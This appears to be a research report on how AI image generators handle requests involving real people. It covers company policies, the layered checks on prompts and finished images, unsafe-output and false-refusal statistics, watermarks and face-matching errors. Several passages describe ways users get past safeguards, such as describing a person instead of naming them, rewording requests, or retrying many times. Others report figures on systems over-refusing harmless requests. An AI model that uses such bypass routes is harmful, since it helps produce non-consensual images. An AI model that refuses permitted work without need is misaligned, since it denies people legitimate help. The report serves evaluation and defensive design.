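| Google, December 2024 | No undisclosed impersonation of anyone, "living or dead", in order to deceive | No NCII and no sexually explicit content | No misleading claims about government or democratic processes in order to deceive |
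| Meta, July 2026, in Axios | No defamatory or violent pictures of real people | No sexual pictures of real people | Not mentioned |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | No deceptive impersonation, defamation or portrayal "in a false light" | No undressing, and no intimate or pornographic pictures of real people | No separate rule |
| Midjourney, undated | Nothing that could serve to harass, abuse, defame or otherwise harm | No nudity or sexualised imagery of anyone | No campaign pictures and no attempts to influence elections |
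| Tencent (Hunyuan Image), in Scenario | "Moderate restrictions" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All of these rules forbid sexual pictures of people who haven't consented, apart from Tencent's, for which there is too little detail to tell. Most also forbid deception or defamation. They differ mainly on pictures that are neither sexual nor deceptive, where several companies' rules don't quite match their own products.

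OpenAI's usage policies prohibit an unapproved likeness only if it could confuse people about what is authentic. Its service terms require express consent for any likeness made from an uploaded photograph. A cartoon of a finance minister made without her consent therefore seems to be allowed if the user types her name but not if the user uploads a photograph of her, although the two cartoons might look the same.

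Google's support page on enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists "using someone's image without their consent" as a sign of misuse. Yet Google's photo-library feature requires permission only from the library's owner. Google's treatment of famous people depends on the product and settings. According to *Enum ProminentPeople.Known*, a reference page for programmers, "prominent people" are allowed by default, but developers can block them. A Google Cloud safety page lists a filter that detects photorealistic images of celebrities.

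An image generator can also be stricter or looser than its company's written rules. Scenario describes OpenAI's image model as "very strict on real people", which is stricter than Jang's essay suggests, though this is one platform's informal rating. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) cites the Grok images as evidence that users ignored the terms and the guardrails failed.

### What the permitted pictures are worth

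Satire has the strongest claim to protection, because it criticises powerful people, who have an obvious motive to stop it. Some of the written rules allow little of it. Midjourney forbids "offensive or inflammatory" pictures of public figures, and good political cartoons are often both. SpaceXSI's ban on showing a person in a false light could, read literally, cover a drawing of a minister juggling piggy banks, because it shows her doing something she presumably never did. OpenAI groups "religious satire" with fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a category of things that its newest image system should protect against.

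Satire rarely needs to look like a photograph, however. A company could allow obvious caricatures and refuse realistic scenes of things that never happened, and cartoonists would lose fairly little. Some satire depends on realism. Brown's series might have had less effect as drawings, though drawings would also have been harder to pass off as real.

Journalists have less need for a generator that depicts real people, because a news photograph is valuable as a record of what happened. They might still want a labelled reconstruction or an illustration for an opinion piece. History teachers have a better case, because many of their subjects died before photography and few pupils will mistake a picture of Julius Caesar for a photograph. Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Its separate *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* also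 count such uses as relevant context.

Ordinary family pictures may well be the most common use. heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* reports that when Google launched its first Nano Banana model, users uploaded huge numbers of photographs to turn people into miniature figures. Each picture matters little, but together they give many people some enjoyment. A strict rule would take that away to prevent harms that most of these users would never cause.

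Nobody has measured that enjoyment the way researchers have measured victimisation. A company comparing the two has surveys of the harm but only anecdotes about the benefits, so it may be tempted to treat the benefits as zero. It can avoid much of the problem by refusing sexual pictures of real people under a separate rule, since such a ban has almost no effect on the family albums and history lessons.

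### The dead

People who have died can neither consent nor opt out, and in many places the law protects them less than the living. Soon after OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, users made videos of historical figures doing things they never did. They also recreated dead entertainers, including the children's television presenter Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the actor Robin Williams (MPR News, 2025). Williams's daughter Zelda called the videos of her father "disgusting" and "not what he'd want" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after what it called "disrespectful depictions" of him.

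OpenAI responded with another opt-out. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025), the company said there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but authorised representatives and estates could ask it to stop the use of a likeness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* found that Sora was soon blocking videos of Michael Jackson.

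This compromise has some merit. Historians and satirists need access to the dead, and requiring an estate's permission first would give it control over how people portray a public life. But the compromise depends on who speaks for the dead person. An estate may care chiefly about licensing income, while a daughter with no legal authority over the estate may be the one who suffers. A great-grandmother in a torn portrait has no estate to contact, and the person asking for the picture is often a close relative.

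How long ago a person died seems a better guide than how famous they were. A mocking video of Napoleon can't hurt anyone who knew him, because they are all dead. Robin Williams died in 2014, and his children can see the videos people make of him. Martin Luther King Jr., who was killed in 1968, is the hardest case, because he is central to American history and some people who loved him are still alive. An exception for education would help, provided the company could distinguish a lesson about him from a video that mocks him.

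### Six requests under the four rules

The table below shows how the rules differ on particular requests. "Opt-out" means the company allows images of adult public figures, refuses harmful content and keeps a list of people who have opted out, and "leave it to the law" means the company adds no restrictions of its own.

| Request | Refuse everyone | Opt-out | Consent first | Leave it to the law |
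|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surprise card of a retiring colleague on a yacht, from his photograph | Refuse | Unclear, since he isn't a public figure | Refuse until he agrees | Make it |
| A cartoon of a finance minister juggling piggy banks | Refuse | Make it unless she has opted out | Refuse unless she agrees | Make it |
| A realistic photograph of the same minister taking a bribe that she never took | Refuse | Refuse as defamatory | Refuse unless she agrees | Make it; she can sue |
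| An advertisement showing a singer who has signed a contract for it | Refuse | Make it unless he has opted out | Make it | Make it |
| A dead grandmother added to a wedding photograph | Refuse | Unclear, since she wasn't a public figure | Depends on who may consent for her | Make it |
| A nude picture of a former partner who hasn't agreed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Make it unless the law forbids it |

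The last column differs from the others on the nude picture and the invented bribe. If a company leaves these requests to the law, it makes the picture and a court may deal with the damage later, which is bad for the former partner.

The rules divide differently over the cartoon. Only the law lets the cartoonist depict the minister regardless of her wishes. Requiring consent first lets her block the cartoon, and so does the opt-out list if she joins it. A company could keep the list but not let people in office use it to block obvious caricature, while still letting them block realistic pictures.

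If the singer has joined an opt-out list to keep strangers from using his face, his entry may also block the advertisement he agreed to. The list would need a way to record exceptions. OpenAI's separate rules for its advertising products, the *Ad tools terms*, sensibly forbid an "unauthorized" likeness or endorsement, which leaves room for an authorised one.

The retirement card is the most ordinary of the six requests, and the opt-out rule OpenAI announced for public figures doesn't determine whether to allow it. The office should get the man's express consent under the company's service terms, but asking him would ruin the surprise. Most offices will make the card anyway, and he will probably be pleased. A consent rule that thousands of people break harmlessly every day makes it harder for users to recognise the cases where consent matters.

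None of the four rules handles all six requests well. A company would do better to require consent when a picture is sexual or used to sell something, refuse realistic scenes that could damage someone's reputation, and allow the cartoon, the card and the wedding photograph. This policy is harder to automate than a blanket refusal, because the company's checks have to identify what the picture shows as well as who is in it.

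## How a hosted system checks a request before and after making the image

A company that wants to allow the retirement card and refuse the nude picture of a former partner needs checks that can tell them apart. If it hosts its model, it can run several on every request. ChatGPT is the easiest system to follow because OpenAI has described its checks in some detail. Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of a former partner and asks for a nude version.

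### The path of one request

The chat model, which is the language model the user talks to, gets the request first and decides whether to call the image generator. Its general training may lead it to decline, which ends the process. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* listed such refusals in 2023, along with classifiers for the text of a request.

If the chat model passes the request on, a separate check compares the text with OpenAI's rules for images. Checking at this stage takes little compute because the system hasn't generated an image yet. The check works well on users who state plainly what they want, but someone who describes a forbidden picture in innocent words may get past it.

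Another model then examines everything the generator will receive, including uploaded pictures. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes it as a "safety reasoning model", trained to reason about the company's content policies. Uploads have also gone through narrower checks, such as a search for known child abuse images and a classifier that estimates whether a photograph shows a real adult or a child. The holiday photograph would pass all of these on its own, which is why Images 2.5 also checks the picture and instruction together.

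There is good evidence that editing systems have needed to check the uploaded picture as well as the written instruction. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 660 pictures with nine general instructions. Half the pictures were unsafe, for instance violent, sexual or hateful. Some instructions asked for neutral edits, such as adjusting the brightness. Others asked the system to hide sensitive details, and others to make the content more harmful or help spread it. Google's Gemini blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions and an OpenAI model blocked 81.6%, but they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures.

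Yang and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to brighten a violent photograph may not be the right response. The systems' other results are harder to excuse, and both systems seem to have reacted mainly to the words of the instruction. When the instruction was harmful, whether the picture was safe made a difference of less than half a percentage point. The OpenAI model refused one harmful instruction every time and allowed another a third of the time, though a moderation tool had scored the two wordings as equally risky.

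Sexual pictures were an exception. The OpenAI model allowed 14.8% of edits to unsafe pictures in that category and 60.4% of edits to safe ones, so the picture clearly affected its decisions. The models in this test were older and smaller than the current ones. The test also left out the hardest case, in which an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding instruction are harmful only together.

If the request passes the earlier checks, the generator may still not produce what the user asked for. ChatGPT's thinking mode reasons about a request before drawing, and OpenAI has trained it to turn a bad request into a safe picture. The user in the example might get a clothed portrait. The safety model then inspects the finished picture before the user sees it and can block it even if the request sounded innocent. The company can also review the account afterward.

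### What the checks caught in April 2026

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 on 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds, not only those of real people. To compare the checks, it generated the pictures and determined which ones each check would have stopped. An automated grader decided which pictures broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements.

In standard mode, 685 pictures broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of them, a recall of 87.3%. The prompt check caught 529, but only 60 of those were pictures the image check had missed, so both checks missed 27. OpenAI repeated the prompts in thinking mode until it had 6,944 pictures, because the first run produced too few rule-breaking ones to measure recall well. The table groups the rule-breaking pictures by which check caught them.

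| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The prompt check mostly caught pictures that the image check would have stopped anyway, but without it the number of bad pictures getting through in standard mode would have risen from 27 to 87. Two checks help most when they make different mistakes. If their mistakes in standard mode had been completely unrelated, about 20 pictures would have escaped both, not far below the actual 27. In thinking mode, 56 would have escaped if the mistakes were unrelated, and 58 actually did.

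Checking both the request and the finished image makes sense because either can contain evidence that the other lacks. A request may name a finance minister and describe a bribe, while the finished image shows only a woman taking an envelope. When somebody asks for a forbidden image in roundabout language, the image reveals more than the request.

Bad pictures got through at almost the same overall rate in thinking mode as in standard mode. The checks missed a larger share of the bad pictures made in thinking mode (12.5%, against 3.9% in standard mode), but that mode produced far fewer to begin with. Its training probably deals with the crude requests, leaving the checks with subtler ones. A company that reported only the recall of its filters would therefore make thinking mode look worse than standard mode.

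OpenAI wrote the prompts and ran the grader. If the grader and the safety model make the same mistakes, forbidden pictures that both miss count as safe. The prompts were also deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive forbidden pictures.

### Images 2.5, and where real people are in the figures

In September OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5 against Images 2.0. The main version showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts, a second version called Flare for 1.41%, and Images 2.0 for 1.64%. The rate for Images 2.0 was nearly twice its rate in April, so the figures from the two system cards are not comparable, and a small improvement from one card to the next may not mean that the system became safer.

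For sexual content, the new system's main version showed unsafe pictures for 0.52% of prompts, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. This fourfold difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in this category, but the percentages would fit 193 prompts, with one unsafe picture from the new system and four from Images 2.0. With so few prompts, the new system's true rate could be anything up to nearly 3%.

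The system's checks blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content, and only 10.4% ended in a harmless picture. For hateful content, 87.7% of prompts ended in a harmless picture. A weakness in the filters would therefore matter much more for sexual images than for hateful ones.

None of these figures covers real people alone, so the card doesn't show how often ChatGPT produces damaging pictures of them. The sexual category doesn't separate pictures of real people from pictures of invented ones. OpenAI counts compromising depictions of real people in a category called "Other", along with religious figures and attempts to defeat the safeguards, among other things. Unsafe pictures made up 1.64% of the results in that category, against 2.08% for Images 2.0, and this difference wasn't significant either. OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes as a new risk of the model, so it would be reasonable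 to expect a separate figure for them.

### The price of refusal

The April test didn't measure false refusals, and a harmless picture that the checks blocked by mistake counted as a safe output.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it reported how often the system produced unsafe output and how often it refused permitted requests. Outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. With checks on only the prompt and the finished image, the unsafe output rate was 4.5% and the false refusal rate was 5.9%. Allowing the chat model to refuse as well cut unsafe output by about a third, to 2.9%, but more than doubled false refusals, to 14.4%.

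Testers' conversations tend to involve borderline requests. On prompts meant to reflect real use, the chat model's refusals lowered correct acceptance only from 0.996 to 0.993, but raised safety only from 0.929 to 0.932. Suppose that one request in a hundred breaks the rules, that safety is the share of rule-breaking requests blocked, and that correct acceptance is the share of permitted requests accepted. In 100,000 requests, the chat model's refusals would then block three more bad pictures and about 300 more permitted ones. Refusing a hundred birthday cards may be justified if it prevents one nude picture of a former partner, but not if it prevents one rude cartoon.

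There is good reason to set the strictness of the checks separately for each kind of content. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) suggests that strict checks on sexual pictures of real people need not block much harmless material. The video generator's checks blocked 98.40% of unsafe sexual content that used a likeness and let through 97.60% of the harmless material. Without a likeness, both figures were lower, at 96.04% and 96.20%. OpenAI doesn't explain why. At launch Sora also blocked depictions of real people who hadn't given consent, so these checks weren't the only protection. They would still miss about 16 of every thousand unsafe sexual videos using a likeness that reached this stage.

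Google has published less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for the model sold as Nano Banana 2, list safety measures such as filtered training data, testing by specialist teams and product filters. They compare the models' picture quality with that of competitors in detail, but give no rates for unsafe pictures or false refusals. Anyone comparing the companies has to rely on researchers who send in requests and count the refusals.

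Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, the first large benchmark of false refusals in image generators. They used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts that look suspicious and 1,785 harmful ones for comparison, then tested generators of the time on samples of the harmless prompts. The privacy column below covers harmless prompts that touch on sensitive information about individuals.

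| System | Refused: privacy | Refused: sexual content | Refused: all harmless prompts | Harmful prompts that led to no harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 36.0% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3, through the developer interface | 7.5% | 34.0% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT | 88.0% | 36.5% | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 14.5% | 62.0% | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 19.5% |

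Cheng and colleagues found that safer models also refused more harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.898. The trade-off varies between models, though. Through the developer interface, DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro and also let fewer harmful ones succeed. The gap between 7.5% and 88.0% for the same image model must come largely from the system OpenAI built around it. Some of the strictness did not improve safety. On illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and only 67% of the harmful ones.

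The absolute rates are far higher than a normal user would have seen, because the researchers kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. The systems also date from 2024 or earlier. Yang and colleagues give more realistic figures for ordinary photographs. When they asked for harmless edits to 200 everyday pictures, Gemini refused 3.6% of requests and the OpenAI model refused 0.7%. For pictures with riskier themes, where some requests were to hide sensitive details, false refusals rose to 14.0% and 11.5% respectively. Both systems refused about a fifth of requests to obscure or anonymise unsafe pictures, so they could refuse a victim who wanted to blur an intimate photograph before showing it to a lawyer.

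Current products still differ widely in how often they fail to return an image. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Some of the prompts were sensitive, but Nano Banana 2 also refused some neutral ones on all three tries, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people.

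Refusal rates vary even more for famous names. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (March 2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues asked 14 generators for images of celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. The 11 hosted models' refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's to about 50% for one of Amazon's, while the three open-weight models refused nothing. Two Amazon models and one from Runway rejected nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or character, but were much more lenient when the prompt described the subject without a name. We can't tell which refusals were correct without knowing what each company meant to allow.

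A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model produces the likeness. Hoag and colleagues illustrate this with 56 attempts to depict the actor Daniel Craig. The generators refused seven. An automatic detector, which is only moderately accurate, recognised Craig in 19 of the resulting pictures and didn't recognise him in the other 30.

A system can respond to a doubtful request by changing the picture instead of refusing. Thinking mode changes the planned picture before making it, and *SafeEditor* (2025) proposes editing an unsafe picture into a safe one afterwards. A system can also rewrite the prompt, but Cheng and colleagues found that this kept the original meaning of only 66.2% of harmless prompts about sexual content. An altered picture is a good answer to the request about the former partner, but it is less useful to an art teacher who asked for a particular classical nude and may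 not be told that the system changed the request.

### Fifty attempts

The leak rates above are for single attempts, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The user therefore has about a 40% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture, which may be all they want.

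Halving the leak to 0.5% would lower his chance to 22%. Suspending him after five attempts would lower it to about 5%, even with the leak still at 1%. Account review can therefore help more than a large improvement in the filters, if it happens quickly.

Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a request that the system has firmly blocked may never work, so 40% is too high for a user who doesn't rephrase. A user who learns from each refusal and rephrases can have a better than 40% chance. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

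OpenAI says that it uses automation and human review to detect patterns of misuse on Sora, and that it removes content and penalises users, who can respond to the decision. Its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 discuss account review mainly for biological weapons, where it suspends some accounts after repeated misuse. Neither card states how many attempts at sexual pictures of real people lead to a suspension, or how soon. OpenAI bans and reports an account after a single upload is confirmed to match a known child abuse image.

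Waiting for a pattern is sensible in other cases, because innocent users also trigger the checks. If a system wrongly flags 2% of permitted requests, someone who makes 100 of them has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. Suspending people at the first flag would eventually exclude most of a generator's most frequent users. Human reviewers can resolve many of these cases, but this reduces privacy because they may have to look at users' photographs and conversations.

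Account review does little about people who try only once. If 100,000 users each make one attempt and 1% of attempts get through, about 1,000 users get their picture and no account stands out. A suspended user can also open another account or move to a different service. Better filters remain the main protection against casual misuse, which the surveys of perpetrators suggest is common.

### What provenance marks do for the person shown

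Some pictures will get through these checks, and the companies also mark the images their generators produce. C2PA is an industry standard for metadata that is stored with a picture and records where it came from. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the image itself. Google uses it for its Nano Banana models, and OpenAI adopted it with Images 2.5 alongside C2PA.

Metadata and watermarks complement each other, because a screenshot loses the metadata but may preserve a watermark. Google also puts a visible mark on pictures from Nano Banana Pro. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that users could easily crop out the visible mark. It also noted that people who see such a picture online may have no tool for detecting SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

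A mark is useful to the person shown mainly as evidence. A woman whose employer has received a faked nude picture of her could use the mark to show that a generator produced the file. A finance minister could use one to rebut an invented photograph of a bribe, if journalists check for it before they publish. OpenAI also has internal tools that help it assess whether a picture came from its products. These might help an investigation, but its system cards don't promise victims access to them.

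A picture without a mark may still be AI-generated, because many generators don't add one and people can remove some kinds. A mark also doesn't show which part of a picture is false. A restored portrait of a great-grandmother could carry the same watermark as a nudified photograph of a colleague, though only the nudified photograph misrepresents someone.

Marking images works much better against deception than against sexual humiliation. People in Kugler and Pace's experiment objected to deepfake pornography even when it was labelled, and a watermark that viewers can't see does less than a label. It doesn't stop anyone from making, keeping or sharing the picture. A company that lets such an image through can't make up for it by marking the file.

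## Recognising a real person and checking consent

A company can apply a rule about real people only if it can tell when a request involves one. Companies look for names in the prompt, use classifiers to estimate whether a picture shows a realistic person, and compare faces with a list of known people. None of these methods shows whether the person agreed to the picture, so some companies also let people register their faces and choose who may use them.

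### Names and descriptions in the prompt

The check that takes the least computation is comparing the words of a request with the names of well-known people. Google Cloud lists one error code for a celebrity detected in the prompt and another for a celebrity detected in the finished image, so either check can block a request by itself.

However, many people share a name. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer posting as mkcoder asked Google's image generator for a close-up of a smartly dressed man called John Smith and got the celebrity code for prompts. Some John Smiths have been famous, including a leader of Britain's Labour Party, but far more are obscure, and this one seems to have been invented. A language model that reads the whole request can do better than a list of names because it can use context, such as a mention of Parliament, which would make the politician more likely.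 Nothing in this request pointed to a particular person.

Name checks also miss people the user describes without naming. A finance minister's country, job and hairstyle may be enough to identify her. In advice to studios that want to draw characters they own, Scenario says that a visual description gets past most name-based filters. Hoag and colleagues saw the same weakness in three generators. A company can extend the text check to descriptions, but a description that fits one famous woman usually fits many invented ones too.

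A text check can also block a request that would make someone less recognisable. *VisualErase* (2026), which presents a method for removing chosen subjects from a model's pictures, reports its researchers' attempts to edit celebrity images with a commercial service in September 2026. The service blocked their first request after generating the image. When they reworded the request as de-identifying a face, the service rejected it before generation, under its public-figure category. The company may have been right not to trust the researchers' stated purpose, since anyone can give a harmless reason for an edit. But the same filter would presumably hinder a journalist trying to disguise a source.

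Name checks do almost nothing for private people, whose names aren't on the list.

### Realistic people, adults and children

Some classifiers check what kind of person a picture shows without identifying them. OpenAI's classifier for uploads to GPT-4o's image generator sorted each picture into one of three categories: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. A picture showing both an adult and a child counted as a picture of a child. In 2025 OpenAI reported testing the classifier on nearly 4,000 pictures, some photorealistic and some not.

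| What the picture showed | Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier rarely missed a person, but it was much worse at telling adults from children. Its recall of 0.776 for adults means it failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. It missed only about 20 people of any age, so it must have labelled at least 186 of those adults as children, or a fifth of the adults in the test. By the same arithmetic, it labelled at most 3% of the children as adults.

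OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to label people as children when their age was in doubt. At launch, nobody could edit an uploaded photograph of a real child, so labelling an adult as a child caused the annoyance of a blocked edit. Labelling a child as an adult removed the protection of the ban. This second mistake is so much worse that a company should accept many misclassified adults to avoid it.

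A service that used the classifier would have to accept even more adults being mislabelled as children in practice than in the test, where children outnumbered adults. Suppose that only one uploaded portrait in ten shows a child. Among 1,000 portraits, the classifier would correctly label 97 of the 100 children, but it would also label between 180 and 200 of the 900 adults as children. About two-thirds of the people it labelled as children would be adults. Most of these adults would probably look young, and the same woman could be refused every time she uploaded her own face. In March 2026, OpenAI still applied stricter limits in Sora to "young-looking persons" as well as children.

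Google leaves part of this choice to the developers who build on its models. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* lists settings that allow pictures of everyone, of adults only, or of nobody.

A person classifier helps protect private people because a company doesn't have to know who someone is to refuse a request to undress them in a photograph. If the company forbids sexual edits to any photograph of a realistic person, a colleague gets the same protection as a film star. A classifier with 99% recall would miss about ten in every thousand such photographs, though other checks might still stop the request.

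The classifier can't enforce a rule that depends on identity, such as an opt-out list, because it doesn't distinguish between the user, her neighbour and the prime minister. It also isn't designed to detect drawings. That is fine for political cartoons, but a sexual drawing of a recognisable classmate would need a different check.

### Matching a face against a list

A company can use face recognition to recognise a particular person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains the method. A neural network turns each face into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. During training, the developer shows the network pairs of photographs and adjusts it until two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people don't. The network learns a general way of describing faces,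 so it can also compare people who weren't in the training data. A company therefore needs only one photograph, and no further training, to add someone to its list of people to recognise.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

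In this invented example, each vector has only three numbers. The company's list has (0.6, 0.8, 0) for a finance minister, and an uploaded photograph produces (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. A stranger's photograph produces (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.48 to the minister's vector. If the company sets the threshold for a match at 0.7, the software reports a match for the uploaded photograph but not for the stranger's.

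Raising the cutoff reduces false matches but makes the software miss more real ones. The Federation of American Scientists illustrates this with a dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared photos of members of Congress with a collection of mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default cutoff of 80%, which was better suited to finding celebrities on social media, and that it recommended 99% for uses such as policing. An image generator's celebrity check is close to the use Amazon described for the 80% cutoff. A false match does less harm there than in policing, but a product with millions of users will wrongly refuse many people if its cutoff is too low.

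A company can compare the faces in uploaded photographs or finished images with known faces. For two video models from the Chinese company ByteDance, Scenario checks reference pictures against the faces of well-known people. *ReVision* (2026), which replaces forbidden content in finished images, used Giphy's celebrity detector to measure how well it had removed famous faces. Matching the finished image is the better way to recognise a minister whom the user described without naming.

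### Why most matches can be wrong

Even a very accurate face matcher can produce mostly false alarms, because it compares every picture with every face on the list. Suppose the list has 10,000 faces and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A picture that shows nobody on the list then has about a 99% chance (0.999999^10,000) of producing no match, so the software wrongly flags about 1% of such pictures.

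Suppose that users submit a million pictures that show no one on the list and 1,000 that show someone on it. At 95% recall, the software catches 950 of the 1,000. It also wrongly flags about 9,950 of the million, so only about 9% of its flags are right. The table varies the example but keeps recall at 95%.

| Faces on the list | False matches per comparison | Innocent pictures flagged, of a million | Share of flags that are right |
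|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 9,950 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 60 million | 167 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 million | 20 | 98% |

The last two rates come from real tests. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested face recognition software for the police in 2023. According to Computer Weekly, at one setting the software produced one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one per 60,000 people with a watchlist of 1,000. Both rates work out to one false match per 60 million comparisons.

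The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best face recognition software in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrongly matched about one search in 300 against a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. That works out to roughly one false match per 500 million comparisons. The software missed about one true match in 2,000.

The invented rate of one in a million is therefore pessimistic for good software and clear photographs. But mugshots show people facing a camera in decent light, while users upload party snapshots and old family pictures. The software that did best at comparing pairs of mugshots missed about one match in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when it compared visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk. A generated face may also be only an approximate likeness. If the company loosens the cutoff to catch such pictures, it moves back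 towards the top row of the table.

A longer list makes recognition less accurate, since somebody on it is more likely to resemble the person in the picture. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises several studies that found this. In one, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of faces, from 1,000 up to 64,000. A short list of people at high risk of impersonation would therefore give a company fewer false alarms than a list of everyone who has ever been on television.

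False matches also tend to affect the same people repeatedly, whereas the calculation treats them as random. If someone looks like a famous footballer, a generator may refuse his pictures again and again. Pictures of invented people can be refused too. In *celebrity or their likenesses*, DoubleM complained that Google's video generator sometimes rejected a picture as a celebrity likeness even though Google's own image model had made it. The picture might have resembled someone famous by accident, or the filter might have been wrong.

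### Errors that differ between groups

False matches are also much more common for some groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they happen even with excellent photographs, because some faces are anatomically similar and the developers may have trained the software on too few people from a group. Better cameras won't fix this, although they help with missed matches.

NIST compared people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists reports that among the ten best systems, the false match rate was 23 times as high on average for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The top system's rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

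Such extreme ratios are uncertain because they divide one small, noisy number by another. Pictures from different countries may also differ in camera quality or in how often they are mislabelled. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that the difference between racial groups was about 1.5-fold in practice. That is far below 23, though he has an interest in reporting a low figure.

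Error rates in police searches have also differed widely by race. Quinn reported that the system British police used to search the Police National Database wrongly identified someone in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, these results came from a lower accuracy setting, and the government had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant bias".

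For an image generator, a false match usually means a refused birthday card, which does much less harm than a wrongful arrest. It is still unfair if the same product refuses one family's pictures 20 times as often as another's. The unfairness depends partly on who is on the list. NIST notes that a search can magnify these differences if the list also includes people from the affected group. A list made up mostly of white American celebrities would produce fewer false matches for West African users but also give West African celebrities less protection. A company should measure false refusals separately for each group before it chooses a cutoff, because a single overall rate can hide differences between groups.

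### Why no list covers private people

A company can collect photographs of 10,000 celebrities fairly easily, but a list that protected everyone would need labelled photographs of everyone. Such a large list would also produce many false matches. With 300 million people on it, even software that makes only one false match per 500 million comparisons would flag about 45% of pictures of people who weren't on the list. And even if the software identified someone correctly, the company still wouldn't know whether that person had agreed to the picture.

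The company should therefore assume that any realistic face in an uploaded photograph might belong to someone who hasn't been asked. It can then decide by what the picture would show, and refuse nudity or a humiliating realistic scene whoever the person is. It can allow the retirement card without identifying the man on the yacht. This won't stop every hurtful picture of a private person, but face matching wouldn't either.

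A database of faces would also be dangerous. The face recognition company Clearview claims to have more than 70 billion face images taken from the internet, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An image-generation company with a similar database could identify strangers in its users' photographs. Police might demand access to the database, or thieves might steal it, and people can't change their faces as they can change a password. The system would also search the database for every face in an uploaded group photograph, including the faces of people who have never used the product.

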